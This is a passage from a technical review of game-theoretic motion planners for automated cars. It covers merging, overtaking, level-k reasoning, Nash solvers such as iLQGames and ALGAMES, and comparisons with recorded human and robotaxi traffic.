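Fisac and colleagues tested that choice in a simulated merge. The automated car started behind the human in the next lane and had to pass before merging in front. With the influence term, it tried to merge before it had passed and collided, whereas without the term it passed and then merged. A planner that planned only half a second ahead passed the human but never merged.

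They also checked whether the five-second game helped merely because it looked further ahead. They extended the short-range planner to two seconds and tried several starting guesses, which made it too slow to run in real time, and it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who held a slow, steady speed, the car braked abruptly and stayed there, because at every step it predicted that she would accelerate as hard as she could for the next second. The longer plan relied more on the human knowing what the car would do. This is good evidence that the assumption about information matters, although the human driver in these tests was also simulated.

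The car drives more cautiously when the modelled human's replies are noisier. With the standard noise setting, the car overtook. When Fisac and colleagues made the modelled human much less predictable, the car stayed behind, because an unpredictable driver is more likely to cause a collision.

The main weakness is the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Adding the human's position across the road raised the grid to about 227,000 points, even with coarser spacing. With that extra information, the car adopted a new tactic in the overtaking test: it drove up behind the human, waited for her to move over, and went round her only if she did not. This was an effective way to get ahead of the human, which the car's objective rewarded, but many drivers would resent it.

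*Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games* (Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues) extends the design to four trucks driving in close formation. A human-driven car in the next lane might cut in between two of them, and the truck directly behind the car plays the game with the car's driver. For the first half-second, the truck assumes that the driver knows its plan, and after that it uses the feedback game. The truck opened a wider gap when another vehicle was coming head-on in the human's lane, and otherwise discouraged the driver from cutting in. A controller that looked only half a second ahead behaved almost the same in both situations. A person drove the car in a simulator, but the tests were individual case studies, so they don't show how a range of drivers would respond.

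### Persuading the other driver to follow

These planners fix the car as leader in advance. In traffic, drivers settle who leads as they go. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) presents a planner that tries to win the leading role. In its model, a follower chooses the plan with the best worst case over everything the other driver might do. A leader assumes that the other driver is following and chooses the best plan accordingly. Each driver estimates the other's role from the other's motion and tends to take the opposite role.

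The automated car plans in two stages. The human may lead or follow in each stage, which gives four sequences. The odds in the second stage depend on how the car drives in the first. For example, if the car accelerates early and the human becomes 80 per cent sure that the car is leading, the model sets the natural chance that the human should follow at 80 per cent. The car therefore benefits from making its intention clear, and it weighs that benefit against the drawbacks of the manoeuvre. A safety rule limits the probability of coming within one and a half vehicle lengths of the other car.

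He and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated junction, where whoever reached the entry line first had right of way. The planner produced trajectories that influenced the simulated human's intention without giving up safety. At its best, this approach lets a car act like a confident driver while keeping a plan in case the human insists on going first.

Each time the car replans, however, it assumes that the human is undecided about its role, with 50-50 odds, so it ignores what its earlier driving has already conveyed. The simulated human also switched roles as the planner's model described, but real people might learn to resist persuasion, as they did with the Stackelberg cars, or use the same tactic by speeding up to look like the leader.

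### Drivers who reason only a few steps ahead

Nash and Stackelberg planners assume that people can work out an optimal reply to an optimal plan. Level-k reasoning assumes much less. A level-0 driver follows a simple habit, a level-1 driver plays a best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. If a level-0 driver in the gap example does nothing, a level-1 driver contributes 1 second, a level-2 driver 0.5 and a level-3 driver 0.75.

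Iterative best response produces the same numbers as level-k reasoning, because each level adds one more best response. If the loop stops after the car's second solve, the car plans to gain 0.75 seconds and expects the human to gain 0.5, as a level-3 driver would. But 0.75 means something different in iterative best response, where it is an unfinished calculation of the equilibrium, and a faster computer would bring the plan closer to the equilibrium value of 0.67.

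In a level-k model, the number of reasoning steps describes the person. A level-1 driver eases off by a full second no matter how fast the car's computer is. The car's best plan against this driver gains 0.5 seconds and has a cost of 0.5. Running the loop to the end would gain 0.67 seconds but raise the cost to 0.56, so the extra computing would make the plan slightly worse. A designer can choose the number of rounds to suit the computer, but has to infer a driver's level from their behavior.

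In *Game theoretic decision making for autonomous vehicles' merge manoeuvre*, Garzón and Spalanzani (2019) used level-k reasoning to merge into a traffic jam. They avoided Nash equilibria because finding one becomes extremely complicated with many players and actions. Their simulated ramp was 25 metres long, and the cars started only 2.5 metres apart, so nobody could merge unless somebody else reacted. Each car observed five areas around it: in front, and ahead and behind on either side. Each area could be off the road, free, or occupied by a slower or faster vehicle. That gives at most 1,024 combinations, few enough for a computer to learn a good action for each.

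The computer learned these actions by trial and error, first against level-0 drivers who followed simple rules, then against the level-1 drivers this training produced, and so on. Most of the computation happens before the car reaches the road. The resulting car merged by making moves that would succeed only if others reacted to them.

A planner has to infer a real driver's level. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, estimate the driver's level, up to 2, and how consistently the driver picks the better option. Their planner searches four steps ahead and treats up to two nearby drivers as players. It also rewards actions that reveal what kind of driver the other person is, such as moving the car half a metre towards its target lane.

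In a simulated lane change, the planner's beliefs about a single opponent were right 85 to 87.5 per cent of the time with this reward and about 81 per cent without it. With two opponents, the gain was about three to five percentage points. The simulated drivers did not follow the level-k model, so this is a fairer test than one in which the model generates its own opponents. But their behaviour was simple, as they kept their distance from the car in front and, in half of the tests, also yielded when the automated car came close.

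Every higher level in a level-k model depends on the choice of level 0. If the level-0 driver in the gap example eased off by one second instead of doing nothing, the level-1 driver would contribute 0.5 seconds instead of 1. Dai, Bae and Isele's level-0 driver treats everyone else as a stationary obstacle, while Garzón and Spalanzani's follows simple rules, so "level-2 driver" means something different in each planner. The approach works best in dense traffic, where a car has to act before it can compute an equilibrium among several drivers, and where people probably do not compute one either.

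### One plan for both drivers

A planner can also choose both drivers' plans together to minimise their total cost. In the gap example, each driver then contributes 0.8 seconds, as two prosocial drivers would, and both do better than at the Nash equilibrium. The computation is also simpler, because it involves minimising one function rather than finding an equilibrium.

The plan depends on the human carrying it out. If the car gains 0.8 seconds, the human's best response is to ease off by only 0.6 seconds. This lowers the human's cost to 0.72 but raises the car's from 0.80 to 1.00, because the car assumed more cooperation than it got. Bansal and colleagues blamed a similar mistake for their selfish car's poor results.

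Joint plans are more stable when only a hard rule connects the drivers, as in the example of the six-second slot. The joint plan is to arrive after five and seven seconds, and once the car follows this plan, the human has no reason to deviate, though the human may have wanted to go first.

Joint optimisation works best when every vehicle is automated and can agree to the plan. Garzón and Spalanzani describe merge planners that rely on shared control of all the vehicles, or on radio communication and strong cooperation to open a gap. They designed their own planner to work without these, because human drivers in a traffic jam don't provide them.

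### Plans that react and plans that don't

The concepts so far differ in what drivers assume about each other. Nash equilibria of the same game can also differ depending on whether drivers use open-loop or feedback strategies. An open-loop strategy is a fixed sequence of controls, such as "brake gently for two seconds, then hold speed". A feedback strategy is a rule that reacts to the state at each moment, such as "brake if the gap is under 20 metres". Iterative best response over trajectories gives open-loop strategies.

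To see the difference, suppose the two drivers in the gap example each adjust twice, once in each half of the approach. Each driver's cost is now the sum of the squares of that driver's two adjustments, plus the square of the part of the gap still missing at the end.

| Nash equilibrium | Each driver, first half | Each driver, second half | Gap | Each driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.48 |
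| Feedback | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 0.52 |

In the open-loop equilibrium, each driver takes the other's two adjustments as fixed. If the car holds back 0.1 seconds in the first half and changes nothing else, the final gap is 0.1 seconds shorter.

In the feedback equilibrium, both drivers expect to respond to any shortfall in the gap at the halfway point. Each makes up a third of it, which is the Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. If the car holds back 0.1 seconds in the first half, each driver adds 0.033 seconds in the second, and the final gap is only 0.033 seconds shorter. Holding back early hurts a driver less when the other driver will make up part of the difference. Both drivers therefore do less at first, and both end up slightly worse off.

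Replanning does not remove this difference. If the car computes open-loop plans and replans halfway, it will also make up a third of whatever is missing. But it chooses its first adjustment without accounting for the human's reaction to it. If the human behaves in the same way, the car could lower its cost from 0.48 to about 0.47 by making a first adjustment of 0.29 seconds instead of 0.4 and leaving more to the human.

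The gain is small here because the drivers mostly want the same thing. It can be larger when one driver wants to hold the other back. Feedback strategies are more realistic, since drivers watch each other, but these strategies are harder to compute because they must cover situations that may never arise.

### Solving for all the drivers at once

Iterative best response improves one driver's plan at a time. A direct solver works on everyone's plans together. In the original gap example, each driver's plan is optimal when a small change no longer lowers their cost, and this gives one equation per driver:

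$$2x_A + x_H = 2, \qquad x_A + 2x_H = 2$$

Solving the two equations together gives 2/3 for each driver in a single step, whereas iterative best response only gets closer with each round. For real trajectories, Newton's method replaces the equations with linear ones near the current guess, solves those, and repeats.

*ALGAMES* uses a version of this method to find open-loop generalised Nash equilibria. It solved a three-car merge in 90 milliseconds and could replan more than 60 times a second. It treats the collision rule as a hard limit. In a generalised game, each driver's equations include a weight on that rule, called a Lagrange multiplier. *ALGAMES* gives all drivers the same multiplier, which affects which equilibrium it finds.

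If the two drivers who both want to arrive after six seconds face the same price, they must miss that time by the same amount, so they arrive after five and seven seconds instead of six and eight. The shared price does not determine who goes first, because both orders solve the equations.

The other direct solver, iLQGames, can find feedback strategies. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, rely on the fact that a computer can solve a game exactly and quickly if the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. The two-stage gap example is a game of this kind. For other games, iLQGames repeats these steps:

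1. It simulates the current strategies to get a trajectory for every driver.
2. Near that trajectory, it approximates the motion as linear and the costs as quadratic.
3. It solves the approximate game exactly, working backwards from the last moment.
4. It moves each driver's strategy a small step towards the solution.

The result for driver $i$ is a rule of the form

$$u_i(t) = \hat{u}_i(t) - P_i(t)\,\delta x(t) - \alpha_i(t)$$

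where $\hat{u}_i$ is the driver's control on the current trajectory, $\delta x$ is how far the vehicles have strayed from that trajectory, and $P_i$ sets how strongly the driver reacts. The last term, $\alpha_i$, shrinks to zero as the method converges. If the human brakes harder than expected, for example, the rule already contains the car's reply.

For two cars and a pedestrian at a junction, iLQGames took under a quarter of a second in total, and under 8 milliseconds per iteration, on one core of a 2017 laptop. In a hardware test, where each calculation could start close to the answer, it took under 50 milliseconds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues contrast this with an earlier best-response planner for two racers that produced two plans a second, although the problems were different.

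ALGAMES reports solving the game about three times as fast as iLQGames when both must satisfy the collision rule equally well. Newer best-response planners, such as the racing planner SGTP, are faster than the one Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite, so speed alone is no longer a reason to reject iterative best response.

Both direct solvers also have weaknesses. ALGAMES applies only a first-order test to its plans, and the plans do not anticipate reactions. iLQGames treats collision rules only as penalties, so a designer has to balance efficient driving against keeping clear of other cars. Each repetition also has to take a small step, typically 1 per cent of the full step, because larger ones often make the calculation diverge. With one driver, a solver can check whether a step has lowered the cost, but in a game a step may lower one driver's cost and raise another's. Convergence is not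 guaranteed, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues point out that the result may not even be a local Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways drivers affect one another.

Computation time also grows quickly with traffic. Each repetition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of drivers multiplied by the cube of the number of quantities describing the scene, so doubling both makes it take 64 times as long. In iterative best response, doubling the number of cars doubles the number of problems in a round, though each problem also has more cars to avoid.

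### Blocking and yielding on a straight

Racing clearly shows the difference between open-loop and feedback plans, because a driver in front wants to make the one behind slow down. *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* describes simulated races on a straight track, in which the leading car started 50 metres ahead with a top speed of 30 metres per second and the trailing car could reach 40. The researchers ran 260 races for each combination of planners and measured how long the trailing car took to get 20 metres ahead.

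In the table, the trailing car uses an ordinary planner, which predicts that the leading car will go straight at constant speed. The last two columns show the results when the trailing car weights collisions ten times as heavily as the leading car does.

| Leading car's planner | Time to pass, equal concern | Collisions | Time to pass, cautious trailing car | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.2 s | 10.8% | 9.3 s | 12.7% |
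| Open-loop Nash | 8.6 s | 0.4% | 10.9 s | 0.4% |
| Feedback Nash | 8.8 s | 0.4% | 14.4 s | 6.7% |

When both cars gave collisions equal weight, open-loop and feedback Nash plans had much the same result, nearly eliminating collisions and delaying the trailing car only slightly. When the trailing car was more cautious, a leading car with a feedback plan often moved across and blocked it, while one with an open-loop plan tended to make way.

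The leading car's objective rewards it for limiting its rival's progress, but an open-loop planner can't act on this because it treats the rival's plan as fixed. For the same reason, Spica and colleagues' drones needed an extra term before they would block. A feedback planner expects the rival to brake when the leading car moves into its path, so blocking increases the leading car's expected reward.

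The blocking led to more collisions. Against the cautious rival, the feedback planner collided in 6.7 per cent of races, compared with 0.4 per cent for the open-loop planner, because the rival did not follow the equilibrium that the leading car had computed. On a public road, the open-loop plan's tendency to make way would usually be an advantage.

Feedback plans gave no consistent advantage to the car behind, and the researchers do not recommend either kind of plan for racing in general. Calculations rarely failed to converge, and when they did, the planner recovered within a few steps.

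When both cars used the same kind of Nash plan, they never collided. When an open-loop car led a feedback car and both gave collisions equal weight, they collided in 10.6 per cent of races, about as often as two ordinary planners did. Both cars were computing Nash equilibria with the same cost functions, but each wrongly predicted how the other would react. When the trailing car gave collisions ten times as much weight, the rate for this pairing fell to 0.4 per cent.

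## How well these models fit human drivers

Most of the planners described so far were tested against simulated drivers, some of which followed the planner's own model. Such tests show little about whether people drive as the models predict. Better evidence comes from recorded traffic, pairs of people driving in linked simulators, and how people behave around automated cars.

### Twenty-five models and one junction

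Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models of drivers' choices with what drivers did. They used a drone to record 43,765 decisions by 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy junction with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada.

The models concern drivers turning left or right, who often have to cross someone else's path. Sarkar and Czarnecki model each turn as a series of games, one starting every second, between the turning driver and the drivers in the lanes that cross the turn. Each driver plans five seconds ahead, choosing a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car or making the turn, and then a trajectory that carries it out. Half of the payoff depends on respecting pedestrians' right of way, a quarter on keeping clear of other vehicles and a quarter on progress. Sarkar and Czarnecki set these weights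 by hand and suggest learning them from data.

People sometimes choose a worse option than the best one available. The models allow for this with quantal response, in which a driver picks action $a$, with payoff $u(a)$, with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda u(a')}}$$

The precision $\lambda$ sets how careful the driver is. At zero the driver chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches an exact best response. In the earlier merging table, if the car waits, the human gets 3 points for holding speed and 0 for easing off. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the human wrongly eases off about 35 per cent of the time. If the car merges ahead, the human scores 12 points less by holding speed than by easing off, and makes that mistake only 8 per cent of the time.

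In ten of the models, drivers ignore what the others want. They choose the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome, or the one with the best worst case, subject to quantal errors. Another ten mix such drivers with level-1 drivers, who respond to them. The last five assume a Nash equilibrium over manoeuvres, from which drivers stray by mistake:

$$P_i(a) \propto \exp\left[-\lambda_i \min_{(a_i^*,\,a_j^*)} \big(u_i(a_i^*, a_j^*) - u_i(a, a_j^*)\big)\right]$$

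The expression in round brackets is what driver $i$ loses by choosing $a$ instead of the equilibrium action $a_i^*$, and taking the minimum selects the equilibrium with the smallest loss.

The models also differ in which trajectories a driver imagines for another driver's manoeuvre. A driver may imagine one typical trajectory down the middle of the lane, that trajectory plus the extremes that the lane and the speed limits allow, or that trajectory plus random variations on it.

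The equilibrium models in which drivers consider the extremes as well as the typical trajectory fitted best. They had the lowest scores on the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Sarkar and Czarnecki also fitted every model to three quarters of the data and predicted the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. The equilibrium models again did better than the others, except for the one in which drivers picture only the typical trajectory, which predicted worse than all 24 other models. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that a planner with time to consider only one trajectory per driver should use one of the simpler models.

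That raises a concern about iterative best response, which also plans against a single trajectory for each of the other drivers. The comparison isn't exact, because iterative best response optimises that trajectory, while Sarkar and Czarnecki's typical trajectory follows a simple rule. But it suggests that an equilibrium forecast can be badly wrong when it treats one predicted path as certain.

The good fit of the other equilibrium models is evidence of which outcomes drivers reach, but little evidence of how they reach them. A driver who has learned that turning cars give way will reach an equilibrium without any rounds of reasoning. In these models, drivers also act strategically only when choosing a manoeuvre. They then pick a trajectory without working out what the others want, whereas iterative best response usually runs over whole trajectories.

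A good fit also does not show which of several equilibria people choose. In the merging table, holding speed belongs to one equilibrium and easing off to the other, so the formula treats neither as an error and gives each a probability of 50 per cent, whatever $\lambda$ is. A model can therefore fit a contested merge well without predicting who goes first. However, every game in the data had at least one equilibrium in which each driver chooses a definite manoeuvre, so iterative best response always had a point at which it could stop.

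The situation mattered more than the choice of model. In one of the two best-fitting models, the average precision was 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for drivers making a right turn. A planner with one fixed error rate would be far too confident in its predictions around left turns. No model fit best in every situation. For drivers on aggressive trajectories, a model in which drivers ignore the others' aims fit best on average.

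### Good enough instead of best

Sarkar and Czarnecki later criticized quantal errors in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021), written with Larson. They object that a low $\lambda$ may mean that drivers are careless, that they don't mind which option they get, or that the model misrepresents their aims. They replace quantal errors with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

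They also give level-0 drivers more realistic habits. An accommodating driver waits if any way of waiting is safe enough for them and otherwise goes, while a non-accommodating driver goes if any way of going is safe enough and otherwise waits. A level-1 driver watches the other driver's moves, infers which habits and safety levels fit them, and plans a response. In the equilibrium versions, drivers may depart from their equilibrium plan if the new plan is safe enough or keeps to the same manoeuvre.

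The test used 1,678 encounters between a turning driver and an oncoming one, from the Waterloo junction and from recordings of junctions in Germany. The table shows how often each model matched what the drivers did.

| Model | Left turns, Canada | Right turns, Canada | Left turns, Germany | Right turns, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating habit | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level-1 driver | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
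| Equilibrium, any safe-enough plan | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, same manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
| Quantal level-k ($\lambda = 1$) | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

A model in which drivers habitually wait fit their behavior better than every model in which drivers think about each other. This is less surprising given that a turning driver usually has to give way. The non-accommodating habit accounts for all the remaining encounters, but that is nearly true by construction, since every decision was either to wait or to go. Sarkar and colleagues leave open the harder problem of predicting when a driver will switch from one habit to the other.

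The scoring was also generous, because an encounter counted as a match if any combination of safety levels would have produced it. The researchers could in effect choose the drivers' caution afterwards. Quantal level-k was scored the same way, except that it also had to give the observed choice a probability of at least half. The "safe-enough" equilibrium had to assume that drivers hardly cared about safety, with an average level between −0.84 and −0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. For that reason, Sarkar and colleagues consider the level-1 model more plausible, despite its lower score.

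### Two people and one merge point

Researchers also cannot choose where the cars start in recorded traffic, so a driver who goes first may be pushy or may simply have been ahead. Siebinga and colleagues built a coupled simulator to separate these explanations, and nine pairs of people merged in it 990 times.

Each trial began in a 50-metre tunnel, where the drivers could watch both cars but not control them. They then had 50 metres to settle who would go first. The cars travelled at about 10 metres per second, but the researchers could make one 0.8 metres per second faster and could put one on course to reach the merge point up to 4 metres ahead. They told the drivers to keep their starting speed but avoid a crash. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from that speed, and after a collision the drivers had to wait 20 seconds.

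Siebinga and colleagues fitted a formula for the chance $p$ that the driver on the left goes first:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.32 + 1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v$$

Here $h$ is the left car's projected lead at the merge point, in metres, if neither car changes speed, and $\Delta v$ is how much faster the left car is, in metres per second. With no projected lead and equal speeds, the formula gives the left driver 42 per cent, which is not significantly different from half. With a projected lead of 4 metres and equal speeds, it gives 99 per cent.

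When both cars would arrive together, the faster one usually goes second. If the left car is 0.8 metres per second faster, for example, its driver goes first only about 5 per cent of the time. The faster car must start further back to arrive at the same time, in this case almost 4 metres behind when the drivers take control, and people apparently let the car that is visibly ahead go first.

In five of the 11 starting arrangements, the same side went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. A sixth had one exception. Differences between drivers therefore affected who went first only when the start was nearly even. Estimates of social value orientation may partly reflect the starting position, since a driver who lets someone in may look prosocial when almost anybody would have done the same there.

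The result also suggests a way to choose between equilibria that takes little computation. The outcome of iterative best response often depends on its initial guess, so a designer could start it from the outcome that the cars' positions make likely. However, the experiment had no right-of-way rules, and on a real ramp those rules might give priority to the driver who would otherwise go second.

Starting position also affected how long the drivers took to get off a collision course, which Siebinga and colleagues estimate at about 1.6 seconds after an even start and 0.6 seconds when the driver who went first had a projected lead of 4 metres. The human therefore takes longer to show their intention after an even start, when a planner most needs to know it.

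### Do drivers keep optimising?

Drivers in the simulator held a steady acceleration and changed it at distinct moments, so plots of their speed contain many triangles. Siebinga and colleagues argue that this contradicts models in which people continuously optimise their acceleration. Such models often penalise the squared difference between actual and desired speed, which produces smooth curves. The researchers advise caution in using game theory to predict what drivers will do.

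For a planner, an error in when a driver decides to brake matters more than an error in how the braking builds up. Suppose a driver slows by 2 metres per second over two seconds. Whether the driver brakes at a constant rate or builds the braking up smoothly and eases it off again, the driver's car ends up in the same position. Along the way the two positions never differ by more than about 14 centimetres, which is harmless. If the driver decides to brake one second later, the car ends up 2 metres further forward, which can use up a good part of the margin in a tight merge. A best-response model that has the driver react immediately to every change in the automated car's plan gets this timing wrong.

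In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) argue that three assumptions of game theory are too strong for traffic: people maximise a payoff rationally, players don't communicate, and (in most traffic models) drivers choose from a short list of actions. Quantal response relaxes the first assumption. The simulations by Bitar and colleagues, in which selfish drivers gained by signalling, weaken the second. Games over whole trajectories don't make the third. But none of these changes produces a driver who keeps to a plan until something goes wrong, which is the behaviour the triangles seem to show.

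The alternative model has four parts. Each driver plans their own next few seconds for speed and comfort. The plan shows in the car's motion. From that motion, the other driver forms a belief about where the car will be at several future moments, including how uncertain those positions are. That driver then compares the belief with their own plan, and the perceived risk is the chance that the two cars will overlap. Drivers change their plan only when the risk crosses a personal threshold.

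Suppose a driver plans to reach the merge point in five seconds and expects the other car to be 6 metres behind by then, give or take 1.5 metres. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so the chance of an overlap is about 16 per cent. If the driver's threshold is 40 per cent, the driver keeps to the plan. The other car then speeds up, and the driver now expects it to be only 4.5 metres behind, which raises the risk to 50 per cent. The driver makes a new plan that brings the risk back under the threshold and sticks to it.

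A driver who plays best responses would have started adjusting slightly at 16 per cent and kept adjusting all the way. The threshold also gives a simple reason why one driver may do all the adjusting. As the cars approach, the risk rises for both, and the more cautious driver reaches their limit first and makes room. The risk then falls, so the bolder driver never has to adjust. A game can reproduce this by giving the two drivers different costs, but in the two-car gap example, even a driver who cares little about the gap helps to open it as long as it is too small.

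Siebinga and colleagues fitted a fuller version to the nine pairs. It adds a lower threshold, so that a driver whose risk has stayed low for a while goes back to their normal speed. It also shifts the thresholds with the cars' positions, because people expect the driver behind to do more to avoid a crash. Each driver has two personal thresholds, and the other parameters are the same for all 18 drivers.

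The simulated pairs collided in 29 of 990 trials, and the real pairs in 28. The speed traces of simulated and real pairs had the same triangular shape, and the model reproduced pairs in which one driver did nearly all the adjusting. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the simulations and 4.5 metres for real drivers. The gaps matched much less well for individual pairs and starting positions, and the model underestimated the effect of a speed difference on who went first. In one arrangement, a simulated driver accelerated, changed tactics and braked to a standstill because the other had begun to brake as well. Real drivers sometimes misunderstood each other in a similar way, but never stopped completely.

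These results are good for a simple mechanism, but they measure fit, not prediction. Siebinga and colleagues set the thresholds using the same trials that they then compared with the simulations, and chose ten further parameters by hand. They compared the model only with people, not with a game model fitted to the same merges, so the study cannot show that thresholds predict drivers better than best responses do. The thresholds are also hard to fit, because whether a driver acts in a trial shows only whether the risk exceeded the threshold.

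Models based on optimisation have also done poorly in some tests outside the simulator. In *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) tested a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning against recordings from a German motorway. Researchers had used the model for interaction-aware control in simulation, but it generalised poorly to real driving. The recordings also showed that drivers in similar situations differ in what they do, such as braking or changing lanes, and in how hard they do it. The threshold model has not yet had a comparable test, since it covers two cars that cannot steer.

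Researchers have begun to run more realistic experiments with two people. In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025), pairs of drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets see the road from the driver's seat and steer for themselves as they meet at a four-way junction without signs. Traffic lights before the junction delay them so that they are likely to arrive together.

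### When the other car drives itself

The discussion so far concerns people driving among people, who may expect something different from a car they recognise as automated. Millard-Ball, a planning scholar, argued in 2018 that road users will take the gap from a car that always yields. The merging table leads to the same conclusion, because if the human is certain that the car will wait, only the equilibrium that favours the human remains.

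In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed how 50 licensed drivers in New York reacted to three kinds of automated car, using data from a simulator study by Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*. The drivers wore headsets and met the cars at a junction with yield signs. One kind always yielded and one never did. The third, which the researchers call contingent, decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. Every car matched the human's speed on the approach, so both arrived at about the same time.

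Adding up the encounters that Broaddus and colleagues list gives these totals.

| Automated car | Encounters | Human crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Contingent | 200 | 58% |
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |

People went first much more often when the car let them. But in about a quarter of the encounters with the car that always yielded, the human still waited and the car crossed first. Each person met each kind of car only about four times, which left little chance to learn how it behaved. Right of way also still had some effect. With the contingent car, humans crossed first in 69 per cent of encounters when they had right of way and 45 per cent when the car did.

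Broaddus and colleagues estimated a response map for each situation, a rule that gives the human's acceleration from both cars' positions over the past three seconds, assuming a half-second reaction time. The maps differed by type of automated car. In one scenario in which the automated car crossed first, people braked when a yielding or contingent car came close, but accelerated towards one that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to be gone in time.

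The maps are rough. Broaddus and colleagues take a mean squared error below 1 as a sign of a good fit, but their acceleration scale runs only from −1 to 1, so a map that always predicted zero acceleration would pass. The differences between the cars are still a problem for planners that use a map to predict the human's response to a plan, as in the method of Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari. A driver can respond differently to the same position and speed depending on what kind of car they think it is, so a map estimated with a timid car could fail after an update makes the car bolder.

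Robotaxis now provide evidence from real roads. Broaddus and colleagues quote a figure of about 400,000 Waymo trips a week in six American metropolitan areas. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for drivers who changed lanes in front of another vehicle in 25,906 nine-second scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded. They found 706 who cut in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 who cut in ahead of a nearby human driver.

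The median cut-in gap was 7.58 metres in front of the automated car and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained among cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). Gaps under 10 metres made up 68 per cent of the cut-ins on the automated car and 52 per cent of those on human drivers. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the automated car, at 9 per cent against 14 per cent.

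Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will not close the gap, or they may have noticed that it brakes smoothly and reliably and correctly judged that a shorter gap is safe. The earlier studies they review are mixed. In a field experiment, Soni and colleagues found that people accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle, which they attributed to its defensive driving. Wen and colleagues found that people also follow Waymo's cars more closely than they follow human drivers. Following a car closely does not gain a driver a place in the queue, so this finding fits trust better than exploitation.

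Alhuraish and colleagues count the speed of the cut-ins as evidence of exploitation. The median driver who cut in on the automated car was 6.9 kilometres an hour faster than it, compared with 3.8 for cut-ins on human drivers. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The automated car was closing in on the other car at the moment of entry in only 61 of the 706 cases.

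The median smallest distance during the lane change was 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the start of the manoeuvre. By the paper's definitions, it should be no larger. The automated car also leaves more room ahead of it than people do, and this alone could change who cuts in and how. The difference in gaps is probably real, since it agrees with the earlier studies, but its size and cause are uncertain.

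Under either explanation, a planner that learned its model of people from recordings of human traffic will overestimate how much space drivers leave for an automated car, and perhaps how much they help it. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, and note that traffic simulators have the same fault because they base their gaps on human drivers. *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) includes such changes in behaviour in forecasts for T-junctions.

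A larger buffer also leaves more room for drivers to cut in, so it could encourage the behaviour it protects against. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour a little, so that drivers can't count on them to give way. That would make the cars harder to exploit, but also harder to predict for a driver who only wants to know whether it is safe to merge.

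Iterative best response does not model how people learn from repeated encounters with a car. It computes the human's reply to the car's plan in the current encounter, using a cost function that stays the same across encounters. People who have met the same car many times also respond to what it did before. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, for example, online drivers learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres.

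## Training driving policies by repeated best response

The planners described so far compute a plan for one encounter and discard it a fraction of a second later. Designers can also use repeated best response beforehand, in simulation, to revise a whole driving policy. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a car observes into its next action. The computer finds a best response by reinforcement learning, trying actions in simulated traffic and making the ones that bring more reward more likely.

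While the other drivers' policies stay fixed, the computer has to train only one driver. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, a paper on games in general, fold the other players into the surroundings. If $\sigma(a_H \mid s)$ is the probability that the human takes action $a_H$ in situation $s$, the car's surroundings change according to

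$$P^{\sigma}(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_H} \sigma(a_H \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_A, a_H).$$

If a simulated human slows down seven times in ten when a car draws alongside, training treats the gap as having a 70% chance of opening.

Training a car against a fixed human policy is different from planning against a fixed human path. In the two-car gap example, the human's best reply is to supply half of whatever the car leaves undone. Iterative best response holds the human's plan at 2/3 of a second, so the car also gains 2/3. A car that trains against the human's fixed policy learns that the human does more whenever the car does less. If the simulated human sees the car's move before replying, the car settles on 0.4 seconds, the plan of a Stackelberg leader. Training can therefore teach a car to rely on other drivers to do more, even though its objective has no term for influencing them.

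### Freezing one policy to train the next

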